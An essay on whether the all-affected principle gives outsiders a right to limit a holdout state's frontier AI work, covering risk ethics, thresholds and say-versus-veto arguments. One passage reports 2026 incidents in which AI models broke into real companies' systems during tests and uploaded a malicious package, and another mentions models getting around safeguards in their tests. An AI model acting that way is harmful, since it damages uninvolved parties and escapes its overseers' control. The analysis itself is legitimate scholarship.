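# Does the risk from outsiders' AI development give the world a right to limit it?

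## The all-affected principle and the two claims drawn from it

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in making it. Political theorists use it mainly to judge who should be included in democratic decisions. For example, a country may hold a fair vote on its trade or pollution policy and still exclude many of the people affected.

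Some governments and researchers want a treaty limiting the most capable AI systems, and some states would probably stay outside it. Those states could appeal to the all-affected principle to demand a part in setting limits that affect them. People inside the treaty could also appeal to it, arguing that if an outside state goes on building dangerous AI, its work affects everyone, so perhaps everyone has a claim to limit that work.

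### Dahl's wording and the Roman maxim

Many scholars credit the modern form of the principle to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that "everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government should have the right ..." Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays on the subject, quote this line and the doubts Dahl raised almost immediately afterward. A city's decisions on schools and zoning affect different people, so each might seem to need its own electorate. People who paid more tax might ask for more votes. A friend from Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in US elections because those elections mattered so much to his country. Dahl found these problems troubling but still thought that nobody was likely to come up with a better general principle of inclusion.

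The idea is much older than Dahl. The political theorist Melissa Lane, writing on climate change in the *Taming Economic Power* part of the volume (Fung and Gray 2024), traces it to a law of 531 under the Roman emperor Justinian. When several guardians shared responsibility for one ward, the law required all of them to consent to any legal proceeding that would end the arrangement. From this came the maxim "what touches all must be approved by all". Medieval lawyers and rulers applied it to public affairs, and in England it came to support the view that everyone must consent to an emergency tax for the defence of the realm.

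The maxim also grew weaker over time. The medieval English jurist Bracton dropped the requirement of approval and asked only that a court summon everyone concerned to a hearing. He also dropped the words "in the same way", so that the maxim could cover people whom the same decision affects very differently. Lane sees this version as a possible model for the modern principle, which would then give the people affected a voice but no veto.

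Theorists disagree about how large an effect must be to count. Robert Goodin extends the principle even to decisions that might possibly affect someone, which seems to give everybody a vote on nearly everything. But Carol Gould, in another chapter of the volume, reserves a right of input for people whose basic human rights a decision seriously endangers. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, counts only effects on a person's ability to govern and develop their own life. Either threshold would exclude most of the trivial cases, and a serious risk of death would meet both.

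The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those whom a decision binds or coerces, as a state's laws bind its residents. Warren grants that this sets a clearer boundary but objects that it leaves out the many effects that cross borders without any government giving an order.

### Why anyone would limit frontier AI by treaty

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the work of building their successors. The case for limiting it starts from the size of the possible harm. In June 2026 a United Nations scientific panel set up to advise all governments warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or in the hands of malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The gravest forecasts concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers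 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that future AI will cause human extinction. That figure summarises expert opinion, which differs widely, but a government could think the matter worth a treaty without fully accepting it.

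Some governments give more immediate reasons. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026), the President of Finland pointed to AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their own tests and exploited vulnerabilities.

National law alone seems a poor answer, because a government can restrain its own companies and still face the risk from a system that someone builds abroad. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September 2026 that AI's risks do not stop at borders, and that voluntary pauses will not help if they are isolated and nobody can verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A government may also fear losing a race, but Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States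 and China. If they are right, a treaty between these two leading AI powers would serve both and would not depend on goodwill.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a possible treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Members would raise the cap in steps as the risk came under control. Finke supposes that the NATO states and China sign, while some states with much less, but not negligible, capacity to build frontier AI stay out. Finke thinks even a low cap would only slow progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Members would therefore still impose some risk themselves.

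No binding global limit on frontier AI exists as of December 2026. Governments held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported. An accord that President Trump reached with US company heads in September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres was still asking states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). "The agreement" and its "members" therefore refer to a treaty that some states might one day conclude.

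### The demand for a say

Suppose that they do conclude the agreement. Members might then refuse to sell advanced chips to a state outside it, or press that state to close a laboratory. Even if they left it alone, a cap on training would delay whatever benefits the next generation of systems might have brought to its hospitals and schools. By the all-affected principle, the people of that state should have had a say, but the members never asked them.

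Small states already complain in these terms about existing rules. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said at the November summit that such states seldom get to give their view on rules that apply to them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mottley also wants every country to have the opportunity to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which a strict cap could restrict. Guterres has similarly said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

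The demand fits the principle well. Gould thinks the principle's main use is for "affected outsiders", people affected by a decision who do not belong to the body that makes it. In Gould's view, the members of that body have to hear from outsiders, not just imagine how they will fare, and outsiders who stand to suffer more than the members may need full representation.

Dahl's "everyone" means persons, but the parties to a treaty are states. A government that demands a seat does so on behalf of its people, who may not have chosen it. This complicates both sides' claims about equally, since member governments would also speak for populations, some of which cannot vote them out.

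### The reversal

Fung and Gray open their volume with a story from Neal Stephenson's 2021 novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire known as T. R. McHooligan decides to tackle global warming by himself, using a gigantic gun in Texas to fire sulphur into the atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight and cools the planet. This gives some places a milder climate or protects them from the rising sea, but it brings worse storms to others and drought to Punjab. Texas does not want to stop him, and the federal government barely notices. Foreign governments have no democratic channel through which to object, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers in the name of "climate peacekeeping", which Fung and Gray note amounts to an invasion of the United States.

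Fung and Gray then suppose instead that the United States governs itself well, and that its citizens expect to gain from the project and fully support it. Under the all-affected principle, the people abroad who stand to lose should have a say, and so should everyone else in the world, because the project affects them all.

That is an argument for having a say, but the soldiers want the gun to stop, which is a stronger demand. The same reasoning applies if we replace the gun with a data centre and McHooligan with a state outside the agreement. The state's AI work endangers everyone, so everyone has a claim to limit it. The outside state invoked the all-affected principle against the members, and now the members, or the world at large, can invoke it against the outside state.

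Writers on AI treaties tend to take something like this for granted. Finke observes that the important risks fall on all of humanity, not only on the states that develop AI, and therefore expects treaty members to press other states to sign. Finke does not argue that members would have a right to do so. The reversal is an attempt to establish that right.

Finke also describes a scenario in which a single state outside the treaty, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build the facilities. Members would then want to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If the scenario is realistic, the outsider endangers people both through its own systems and by giving members a reason to abandon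 their restraint. But the second danger depends on the members' own choices, and it is not obvious that the outsider should be held responsible for those.

The comparison with the novel is loose in some respects. McHooligan's sulphur certainly changes the weather, while an AI project may harm nobody. McHooligan is also a private person whose government could stop him, whereas the reversal targets a government. And he has not turned down any agreement, because nobody offered him one.

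### Holdouts and excluded states

A holdout is a state that could join the agreement, declines, and keeps developing frontier AI. An excluded state had no fair chance to shape the agreement or to join it. International lawyers call both non-parties, but the two states can reasonably complain of different things because only the holdout turned down a fair chance to take part.

Most of the world is closer to being excluded. Guterres said, in remarks carried by allAfrica, that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. They have a strong case for a say. Presumably none of them builds the frontier AI that endangers others, so the reversal does not apply to them.

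Real cases could be harder to sort. If the NATO states and China wrote the text between themselves and then invited India to sign it unchanged, India would have a chance to join but no chance to shape the terms. If it refused and carried on building, members would call it a holdout, and it would reply that a finished document is hardly a fair offer. That reply seems good, at least until the members offer to reopen the terms.

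If an excluded state builds frontier AI, its systems are as dangerous as a holdout's would be, so an argument from danger alone would treat the two alike. But the members have less right to impose terms on the excluded state, because they could have brought it in and chose not to. The reversal is therefore strongest against a true holdout.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the reversal runs as follows.

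1. A holdout's frontier AI work puts people everywhere at significant risk.
2. People whom a decision puts at significant risk have a claim over that decision.
3. Their claim extends to limiting the work, and not only to a hearing about it.
4. Others may limit the holdout's work without the holdout's consent.
5. Members of the agreement may do the limiting on everyone's behalf.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim whose truth varies from one holdout to another. A state far behind the leading developers may add little danger for now, while one close to them, or about to acquire the chips, may add a lot. The premise does not cover members, but they would still be training powerful systems under a cap like the one Finke describes. Anyone who accepts that risk grounds a claim against a holdout should accept that it also grounds some claim against members. At present, with no agreement in force, the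 states that host the leading laboratories are doing the work that most clearly fits premise 1.

Premise 2 is the all-affected principle applied to risks instead of effects. Lane argues similarly about climate change, treating wrongfully imposing a risk of harm on people as one way of affecting them. A defender of the all-subjected principle would reject this premise, because a laboratory in one country does not bind or coerce anyone in another.

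The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is larger than it looks. Fung and Gray list several ways to give people influence over a decision. People may vote on it, speak in a council or protest in the street, or the law may require the decision-maker to review how its choices affect them. All of these except the vote leave the decision with whoever already held it, as did Bracton's summons to a hearing. A right to limit someone's work is stronger, and it looks more like the protection people ordinarily claim against dangerous conduct than like a share in a decision. So premise 3 may need support from outside the all-affected principle.

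Premise 4 is in tension with the holdout's independence. Treaties ordinarily bind only the states that join them, and a self-governing people can object when outsiders overrule it. Fung and Gray report a version of this worry from the political theorist Anna Stilz, who argues that the all-affected principle can undermine a group's self-determination by giving influence to people who do not share its political will. The worry is weaker where a group's choices endanger outsiders' lives, but it remains. A holdout could add that its own people are also at risk and have judged the risk worth taking.

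Premise 5 concerns the agent. Standing is an entitlement to act on a matter, and someone may have standing to complain of a danger, to share in the decision about it, or to enforce a limit. Premises 1 and 2 might give everyone on earth standing to complain, but it would not follow that a group of powerful states has standing to enforce. The old guardianship law also dealt with people who act for somebody else. Lane points out that each guardian's right to take part came from an earlier appointment to the role, but nobody has appointed the members of an AI agreement to act for humanity.

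### The rival conclusion

A critic can accept the first two premises and still deny that members may set limits on their own. If everyone at risk has a claim over the holdout's work, so do the people of the states that never joined, and so do the holdout's own citizens. Members acting alone would leave them all out, which is the fault the principle is meant to correct. On this view, only a body that represents everyone affected, including holdouts, may decide what limits to set and on whom. The all-subjected principle also lends this some support, because members that enforce limits on a holdout are coercing it, which gives its people a further claim to a say.

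Guterres takes a similar position. According to allAfrica, he holds that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* quotes the UN's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that all 193 member countries now have a seat at the table. But a seat at the Global Dialogue only gives a country the right to speak in a forum that makes no binding rules. The rival conclusion calls for an inclusive body with the power to limit anybody's AI work, and no such body exists.

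This leaves an opening for a holdout, which could insist on an inclusive decision and then try to prevent one. Medieval courts had the same problem. Parties could drag a case out indefinitely by ignoring a summons or demanding that the court call more people, some of them overseas or in the Holy Land. Lane describes how the courts, needing a way to close proceedings, came to treat a summons as enough if it gave each party a real opportunity to speak. A similar rule for AI would require members to offer the holdout a genuine part in the decision before limiting its work, and would let them go ahead if it stayed away. It would not settle what they may do to a holdout that takes part, argues its case and loses.

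## Whether being put at risk counts as being affected

According to Premise 1, a holdout's work puts people everywhere at risk, but a holdout might build frontier AI for decades without hurting anyone. If being put at risk does not count as being affected, the reversal fails at the start, however large the risk.

### Actual and possible effects

The most natural reading of the principle includes only the people whom a decision actually affects. Robert Goodin (2007) argued that this reading is incoherent, and *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi 2016) sets out the reasoning. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Anyone applying this reading would therefore have to wait until the decision was made to learn who should have taken part.

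Lagerspetz (2015) gives an example in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. A group must choose between an option that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. On the actual-effects reading, only A had a right to take part if the group picks the first option, and only B if it picks the second. It seems much more plausible that both had an interest in the choice all along.

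So the principle has to count everyone whom any option on the agenda would affect. But the choice of agenda affects people too. When a council votes between two sites for a rubbish dump, it has already made a choice that matters to people living beside a third. Goodin therefore concluded that everyone who might possibly be affected by any possible decision, on any possible agenda, should have a say. Since a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could always be spent on another, this includes nearly everybody, and Goodin accepted that in principle "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything".

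Goodin allowed one softening, from "possibly" to "probably". Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, uses the softer wording and still arrives at a single worldwide electorate, though he grants that this may be politically impossible and perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is.

Part of this supports the reversal. Goodin's reasoning gives people abroad a claim while a holdout is still deciding whether to start a large training run. On the actual-effects reading, they would gain a claim only once the finished system had hurt them, and after an extinction nobody would be left to hold one.

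The change from "possibly" to "probably" creates a problem, however. If the system has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everybody, it probably will not do so. People abroad could say that the system will probably affect them in milder ways, through jobs or prices, but the reversal does not depend on those effects. A defender of the reversal has to say either that a very large harm counts even when it is improbable, or that exposure to the risk is itself an effect.

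The rival all-subjected principle also faces Goodin's puzzle because, as Koenig-Archibugi points out, whether a government coerces someone depends on who makes its decisions.

### Whether the principle can still draw a boundary

Lagerspetz agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and takes this as a reason to give up the principle in its usual form. People adopted it because it seemed to show where the boundaries between decision-making bodies should lie. On Goodin's reading the ideal case has no boundaries, so the principle offers no guidance when practical limits force us to draw some. If humanity as a whole cannot vote on some question, it does not follow that a state should decide it instead, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

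Goodin argued that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz doubts this. If a decision matters to 1,000 people and a million others may vote on it, many of the million will vote from prejudice or trivial interest, and they can outvote the thousand.

A risk of extinction avoids much of the objection. When everyone could lose their life, nobody has to separate the affected from the unaffected, and there are no unaffected people to outvote the rest. Lagerspetz also observes that if people get a say because of their interests, those with more at stake should get a larger say, which is hard to reconcile with equal votes. But when every voter's life is at stake, a say in proportion to the stakes would be roughly equal anyway.

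But the boundary problem returns as a question about which decisions count. A dangerous training run needs chips, electricity and well-taught engineers, so a holdout country's university budget also contributes to the danger, and it would be absurd to give the whole world a claim over that budget. Koenig-Archibugi's reply to Goodin helps somewhat. Early decisions restrict the options open to later ones, and so shrink the group that the later ones can affect. If a limit already fixed how large a training run could be, a country's choices below that limit, such as which hospitals should use AI, would mostly concern its own people. The world's claim would then apply to the limit, not to those choices. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is enough to give the world a claim, and Goodin's argument doesn't include a threshold.

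### Risk that comes to nothing

Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk", a term that comes from Judith Thomson. In a standard example, a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun does not fire, and you never find out. Nearly everyone thinks the friend did something wrong, but it is hard to say what you lost.

The sleeper may have lost nothing. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, considers two ways a risk could harm someone. It might lower their well-being directly, by frustrating a preference or setting back their interest in autonomy, or it might do so through its consequences, such as distress. Maheshwari finds only the second plausible. If that is right, the sleeper was not harmed, and neither is a farmer who has never heard of the holdout's laboratory. Someone could go further and hold that an unrealised risk wrongs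 nobody. On this view, the friend has a bad character and the law should punish such conduct to deter others, but the sleeper has nothing to complain of.

Part of the disagreement is about what a risk is. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* argues that subjective risks, meaning those defined by what a reasonable person would estimate from the evidence, do not harm. The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a useful example. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though their written report still called for further work, and the test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in one sense nobody was ever in danger of that. But the people in charge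 did not know this, and they took the gamble for the whole world without asking.

If the rest of the world had a fair complaint about this, then people can have a complaint about a risk that exists only relative to the evidence. They could have such a complaint against a holdout. Even if scientists one day established that systems of the kind it built could never have escaped human control, it would still have gambled with everyone's lives.

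Several philosophers locate the complaint in the relationship between the person who imposes a risk and the person who bears it. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's way. Even if the person never steps on one, they have fewer safe options, and whoever laid the traps has wrongly assumed authority over that person's life. Rahul Kumar holds that a drunk driver wrongs the people on the road by breaking a standard of care they were entitled to expect.

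Oberdiek's account seems to fit local dangers better than global ones. You can usually walk round a trap, but a risk of extinction leaves no safer route. It therefore makes every option slightly worse, and at one chance in 10,000 most people would not change their plans. Oberdiek could reply that a person with no safe option left is worse off than one who has lost only a few. That reply is fair if the risk is large.

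In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that these accounts overlook the importance of power. They borrow the idea of domination from republican political theory, where it means being subject to someone who can interfere with you at will and with impunity. An enslaved person with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes.

One of their cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving cars on the city's streets. In 2018 residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. One resident, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit by one of the cars, said he did not want to be "their real-world mistake". Companies had moved their testing to Arizona from states such as California because the rules were looser, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the protesters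 had a complaint even though the cars never injured them, because their safety depended on the will of people they could not check or challenge.

This account fits a holdout closely. People abroad cannot vote its government out or move beyond the reach of its AI. Their complaint would hold whether or not anyone dies, and whether or not risk is strictly a harm. The account also supports the all-affected principle without depending on Goodin. Fung and Gray describe a version of the principle, defended by Gray, on which people should have influence when others hold power over them, however that power is used. A holdout could make the same complaint about members, since Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that domination can be mutual, as between two drunk drivers.

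### Driving and the paralysis problem

Anyone who drives a car puts other people at risk. If people had a right not to be put at any risk, almost everything people do would violate it. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. One alternative is to allow any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, but that would permit a grave danger to a few people for small gains to many. Contractualists look instead for rules that each person could reasonably accept, but have had difficulty stating them precisely.

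*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways a defender of the right might respond to this problem. The right might apply only above some threshold of risk, or people might be free to impose risks as long as they compensate those they expose. Both responses face serious practical difficulties, and the paper concludes that paralysis looks fatal to the right unless someone can justify a threshold.

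Compensation is hopeless in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. This also rules out one of Goodin's own fallback proposals, a system of international law that would make states compensate outsiders whom they had affected without consulting. (Robert Nozick's better-known proposal, to compensate people whom others forbid to take risks, concerns the holdout's losses.)

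Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, has a more promising answer. He argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it when the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. Driving passes this test, at least roughly, since the people drivers endanger also benefit from the roads. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination.

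Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) collects further considerations from the literature, including whether the possible harm is great, whether the people exposed consent, who benefits and who decides. Slightly endangering pedestrians by driving fast would seem right if we were taking an injured stranger to hospital, but not if we were doing it to heighten somebody's pleasure.

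Most of these considerations count against a holdout. The possible harm could hardly be greater, and the holdout acted without the consent of anyone abroad. It has a better case on benefits. If its AI would produce medicines for the whole world, its work starts to resemble the drive to the hospital. But Hansson's test requires a system that works to the advantage of the people exposed, and a holdout has by definition rejected the only arrangement on offer for sharing the risks of AI.

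### How much risk is tolerable

Häggström, a mathematician, discusses the threshold with AI companies in mind. In the paper's opening example, you are in a taxi with your two closest family members, and a bridge ahead is starting to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Of course you decline. Häggström compares this with the decision Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 over whether to release GPT-5. The potential benefits of GPT-5 were far greater than five minutes saved, but so were the stakes. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

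Häggström would not object to a 1 in 10^30 chance of catastrophe, which is less than the risk anyone takes by crossing a street. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström gives that number serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute how to respond to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Including Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future people would raise the number to 10 billion, but Häggström sets that calculation aside because the people alive now are reason enough to act.

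The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept to get advanced AI. His own is 2 percent, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure but places his far below the present risk, which the paper puts in the double digits. On this view, developers have to show that a system's risk is small before they deploy it, and so far they have not.

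Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If every new model carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have less than a 50 percent chance of surviving 35 of them. Risks from holdouts accumulate in the same way, so a tolerable level of risk would have to cover the combined risk from all the world's AI projects.

A Faust parameter is also personal, which makes it awkward to use between countries. The citizens of a holdout might accept a 2 percent risk while people elsewhere accept only 0.02 percent. If the most cautious person on earth sets the limit, we are back to paralysis. If the holdout sets it, everyone else lives with a risk they didn't choose, which was the original complaint. Some common limit seems necessary, but we can't work out who should set it from expected deaths or from anyone's personal parameter.

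Häggström finds consent just as awkward. Informed consent requires a right to refuse, as patients have in medicine, but no large engineering project would go ahead if everyone could refuse it. Häggström therefore drops the medical model but still asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. According to the paper, no country has held such an election. Even if a holdout did, it would have the consent only of its own people.

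### What the estimates and the 2026 incidents show

Experts' probabilities for an AI catastrophe are judgements, and they vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects several from 2023 to 2025. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put at least a 10 percent chance on an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent that year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

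The survey figure applies only if someone builds such AI, and Amodei's includes disasters short of extinction. All the figures are for AI development as a whole, and none is an estimate of how much of the risk comes from a single holdout. Still, premise 1 can hold even if the figures are much too high. Someone who thinks 10 percent is a thousand times too high still believes in a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths, though almost certainly nobody would die. A critic who thinks even this figure is thousands of times too high can reject the premise.

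Events in 2026 gave people outside the laboratories a more concrete complaint. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analysed four cases, disclosed from late July onwards, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*;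 The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

The companies these tests reached had no part in the decision to run them. They were actually affected, so the case for counting them doesn't depend on Goodin's argument about possible effects. The incidents are weaker evidence about extinction, because the damage was far smaller. They do show that some of the best-resourced developers in the world can lose track of what their systems are connected to, and it would be surprising if a holdout with less money and experience did much better. But the laboratories involved were American, so the incidents are more direct evidence about the United States, a likely member, than about any holdout.

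### How much one holdout adds

The relevant number for premise 1 is the risk that the holdout adds. Suppose the members' AI work has a chance *m* of causing extinction and, if it does not, the holdout's work has a chance *h* of causing it. The total risk is *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*, of which the holdout adds (1 − *m*)*h*. The values below are invented to show how these risks vary with *m* and *h*.

In the first case, the members have not stopped, the holdout is years behind them, and the members' chance of causing a disaster, *m*, is 10 percent. The holdout's chance, *h*, is small, because by the time it catches up with today's leaders, their later systems will either have caused a disaster already or be strong enough to help contain a weaker newcomer. If *h* is one in 10,000, the holdout adds 0.009 percentage points to the total risk, or 720,000 expected deaths. The members' own work accounts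 for 800 million.

Now suppose that the members have stopped, so *m* is zero and the holdout has time to catch up. If it has a one-in-four chance of reaching superintelligence during the halt, and its system would carry the same 10 percent risk as anyone else's, then *h* is 2.5 percent and the holdout adds 200 million expected deaths. The total risk has fallen to about a quarter of what it was, but all of it now comes from the holdout, even if nothing in its laboratories has changed.

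| | Risk from members | Risk added by the holdout | Expected deaths added by the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members have not stopped | 10% | 0.009% | 720,000 |
| Members have stopped | 0% | 2.5% | 200 million |

A treaty like Finke's, which caps training without ending it, would fall between the two rows. How fast the second row could become real depends on how far behind the holdout is. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach today's frontier in a couple of years, though getting from there to superintelligence could take much longer. For a state with no large stock of chips and no leading laboratory, the added risk is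 close to zero in both rows.

The holdout could object that it became a threat because the members restrained themselves. This objection does not seem strong, because what counts as reckless often depends on what other people are doing. A motorist has to slow down near a school even though somebody else decided to build it there. The objection is stronger before the members have stopped, when their own work is the larger danger and the holdout can fairly ask why it should go first.

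Counting only the risk each developer adds can also excuse too much. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier systems, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Five equally advanced developers could each say this truthfully. Each would add little risk, because the other four would build similar systems anyway, but together they would impose all of it. So if several developers are close to the frontier, it makes more sense to hold them responsible as a group than to judge each by the risk it adds. A holdout cannot use Musk's excuse if the members have really stopped, unless another holdout is close behind it.

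## Whether being affected gives a say, a veto or a right to protection

Suppose a holdout accepts that its AI work puts people everywhere at risk, and that this gives them some claim over the work. Before each large training run, it publishes the evidence, invites the world to comment and answers every objection, then goes ahead anyway. Whether it has met the claim depends on what the people at risk were entitled to, and the all-affected principle is not clear enough about that to support the reversal.

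### A say, a veto and a limit

People at risk might want a say (a share in making the decision), a veto (the power to block it), or a limit on what anyone may decide. The residents of a town have a say in its budget, and a homeowner has a veto over the sale of her house. A limit forbids the council to close the town's only mosque for being a mosque, even if everyone except the worshippers votes to close it.

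Most statements of the principle give affected people only a say. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* collects several, which range from playing "some part" in a decision to having a vote on it. On his own reading, the right kind of influence depends on how a decision affects someone, so it could be a vote, a veto or only a right to join the discussion.

One of Arrhenius's examples suggests why a say may not be enough. The US government plans to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and predicts that the fallout will kill several people. It can test over the Nevada desert, where only Americans would suffer, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. In a referendum, Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border. Arrhenius uses the case to show that a vote within one country can be undemocratic. But giving every Mexican a vote would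 not obviously help, since the United States has more than twice as many people as Mexico. Giving more weight to those with more at stake, as Arrhenius would, might save the Mexicans, but the test might then move to Nevada and kill Americans. Most people would probably support a limit that bars the government from running a test that kills bystanders, whoever votes for it.

A holdout could win a weighted vote too. Suppose its project has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everybody, and each person's influence matches their stake, adjusted for probability. The 8 billion people abroad each stand to lose a ten-thousandth of a life, or 800,000 lives in total. The holdout has 50 million citizens, and each expects a gain worth a fiftieth of a life, even after allowing for the risk. Their stakes add up to a million lives, so the project wins. (The figures are invented, and with slightly different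 ones the project would lose.) People abroad would have had all the say the principle gives them and would still be in danger. Someone who cares only about total expected gains and losses might accept this, but anyone who finds the reversal attractive presumably would not.

A veto would protect them better, but it has other problems. Giving one to every person would cause paralysis. If the world held a single veto and used it by majority vote, the majority could give up the minority's protection. Holders can use a veto for any reason, so a rival government could use it to protect its own software industry. They can also sell it, as a poor country might by approving the holdout's project in return for cheap access to the finished system.

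The political theorist Joseph Carens discusses a similar bargain in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024). Some people argue that rich countries would admit more temporary workers if they could give them fewer rights, and many would-be migrants might agree to the exchange. Carens replies that their agreement does not make it permissible, because "desperate people will agree to almost anything". On this view, deciding who should have a say is not enough, because "some options should be off the table". The reversal depends on a similar claim, that if the danger is too great, the holdout should not be able to buy off, outvote or out-argue the people who face it.

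### Four suitors and one bride

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues against the idea that people have a right to a say in whatever importantly affects their lives. Four men propose marriage to a woman. Her answer will affect all of them, and anyone else who hopes to marry one of the four, but nobody thinks that she and the men should vote on it. If the conductor Arturo Toscanini had retired, most of his orchestra's musicians would have had to take worse jobs, but they had no right to a say in whether he did. People who borrow your bus for a year may come to depend on it, but they do not get a vote on whether you can have it back.

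Nozick concludes that some ways of affecting people, such as killing them, violate their rights and are forbidden. Others are within the rights of the person acting, who should still consider everyone else. Beyond these two kinds, he doubts that any important decisions remain in which people could have a right to a say.

This is a problem for the reversal, because a say does nothing useful whether or not the holdout's work violates people's rights. If it does, the work is already wrong, and giving those people a vote on it would leave them open to being outvoted, like a man with one vote among several on whether to cut off his arm. If it doesn't, people abroad have no more claim over the work than the suitors have over the bride.

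The holdout should hesitate to use this argument, because it also weakens the holdout's own demand on the members. A country that stops selling advanced chips to the holdout looks like the owner of the bus. The holdout's hospitals may have come to rely on the chips, but the seller never promised to supply them forever. Pressing the holdout to close a laboratory is different, because it goes beyond withholding a benefit.

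Arrhenius thinks the suitors are no threat to the principle, because the bride has a veto over her own marriage. The suitors may plead their case, but she is free to ignore them. He also questions another of Nozick's examples, Thidwick the moose, who wants to cross a lake to find better food while other animals are living in his antlers. Nozick thinks it absurd that Thidwick should have to obey their vote. Arrhenius replies that perhaps the animals should have a veto if they could reason and the crossing were a matter of life and death for them but only of better food for Thidwick.

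The people endangered by a holdout have a better case than the animals, because the holdout would expose strangers to a new danger, while Thidwick would only stop carrying his passengers. But the animals' veto depends on a judgement that their lives matter more than his grass, and the bride's on a judgement that her marriage is hers to decide. Knowing that a choice affects someone is not enough to make either judgement. Arrhenius accepts that the principle needs a theory of which effects matter and how much influence each should give, and he does not claim to have worked one out. If that theory gives people a veto over anything that seriously endangers their lives, it will already include a right to protection.

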